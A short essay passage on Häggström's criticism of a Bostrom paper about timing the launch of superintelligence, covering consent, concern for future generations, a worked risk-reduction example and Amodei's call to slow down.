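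The sharpest criticism of Bostrom's paper is about consent. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, says that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also thinks most people would be baffled by an offer to live to 1,000 in return for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. He is guessing, but many people probably do care about things Bostrom's model leaves out, such as whether humanity continues after they die.

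Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the starting risk is 20% and safety research halves it every year. In Bostrom's model, people who care only about their own lifespans should wait 2.6 years and launch with a risk of 3.4%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for people not yet born, they could wait a little over eight years, and the risk would fall to about 0.06%.

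Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström regards this as a convenient way to avoid responsibility for a paper that politicians and executives might take literally. He especially feared the paper would encourage Amodei. In September, however, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

Consent is a problem for a slowdown too, since nobody has asked the patients who would die waiting. But the two cases aren't quite alike, because a delay withholds a treatment that doesn't exist yet, while a failed launch would take away the lives people already have, including those of people who wanted to wait.
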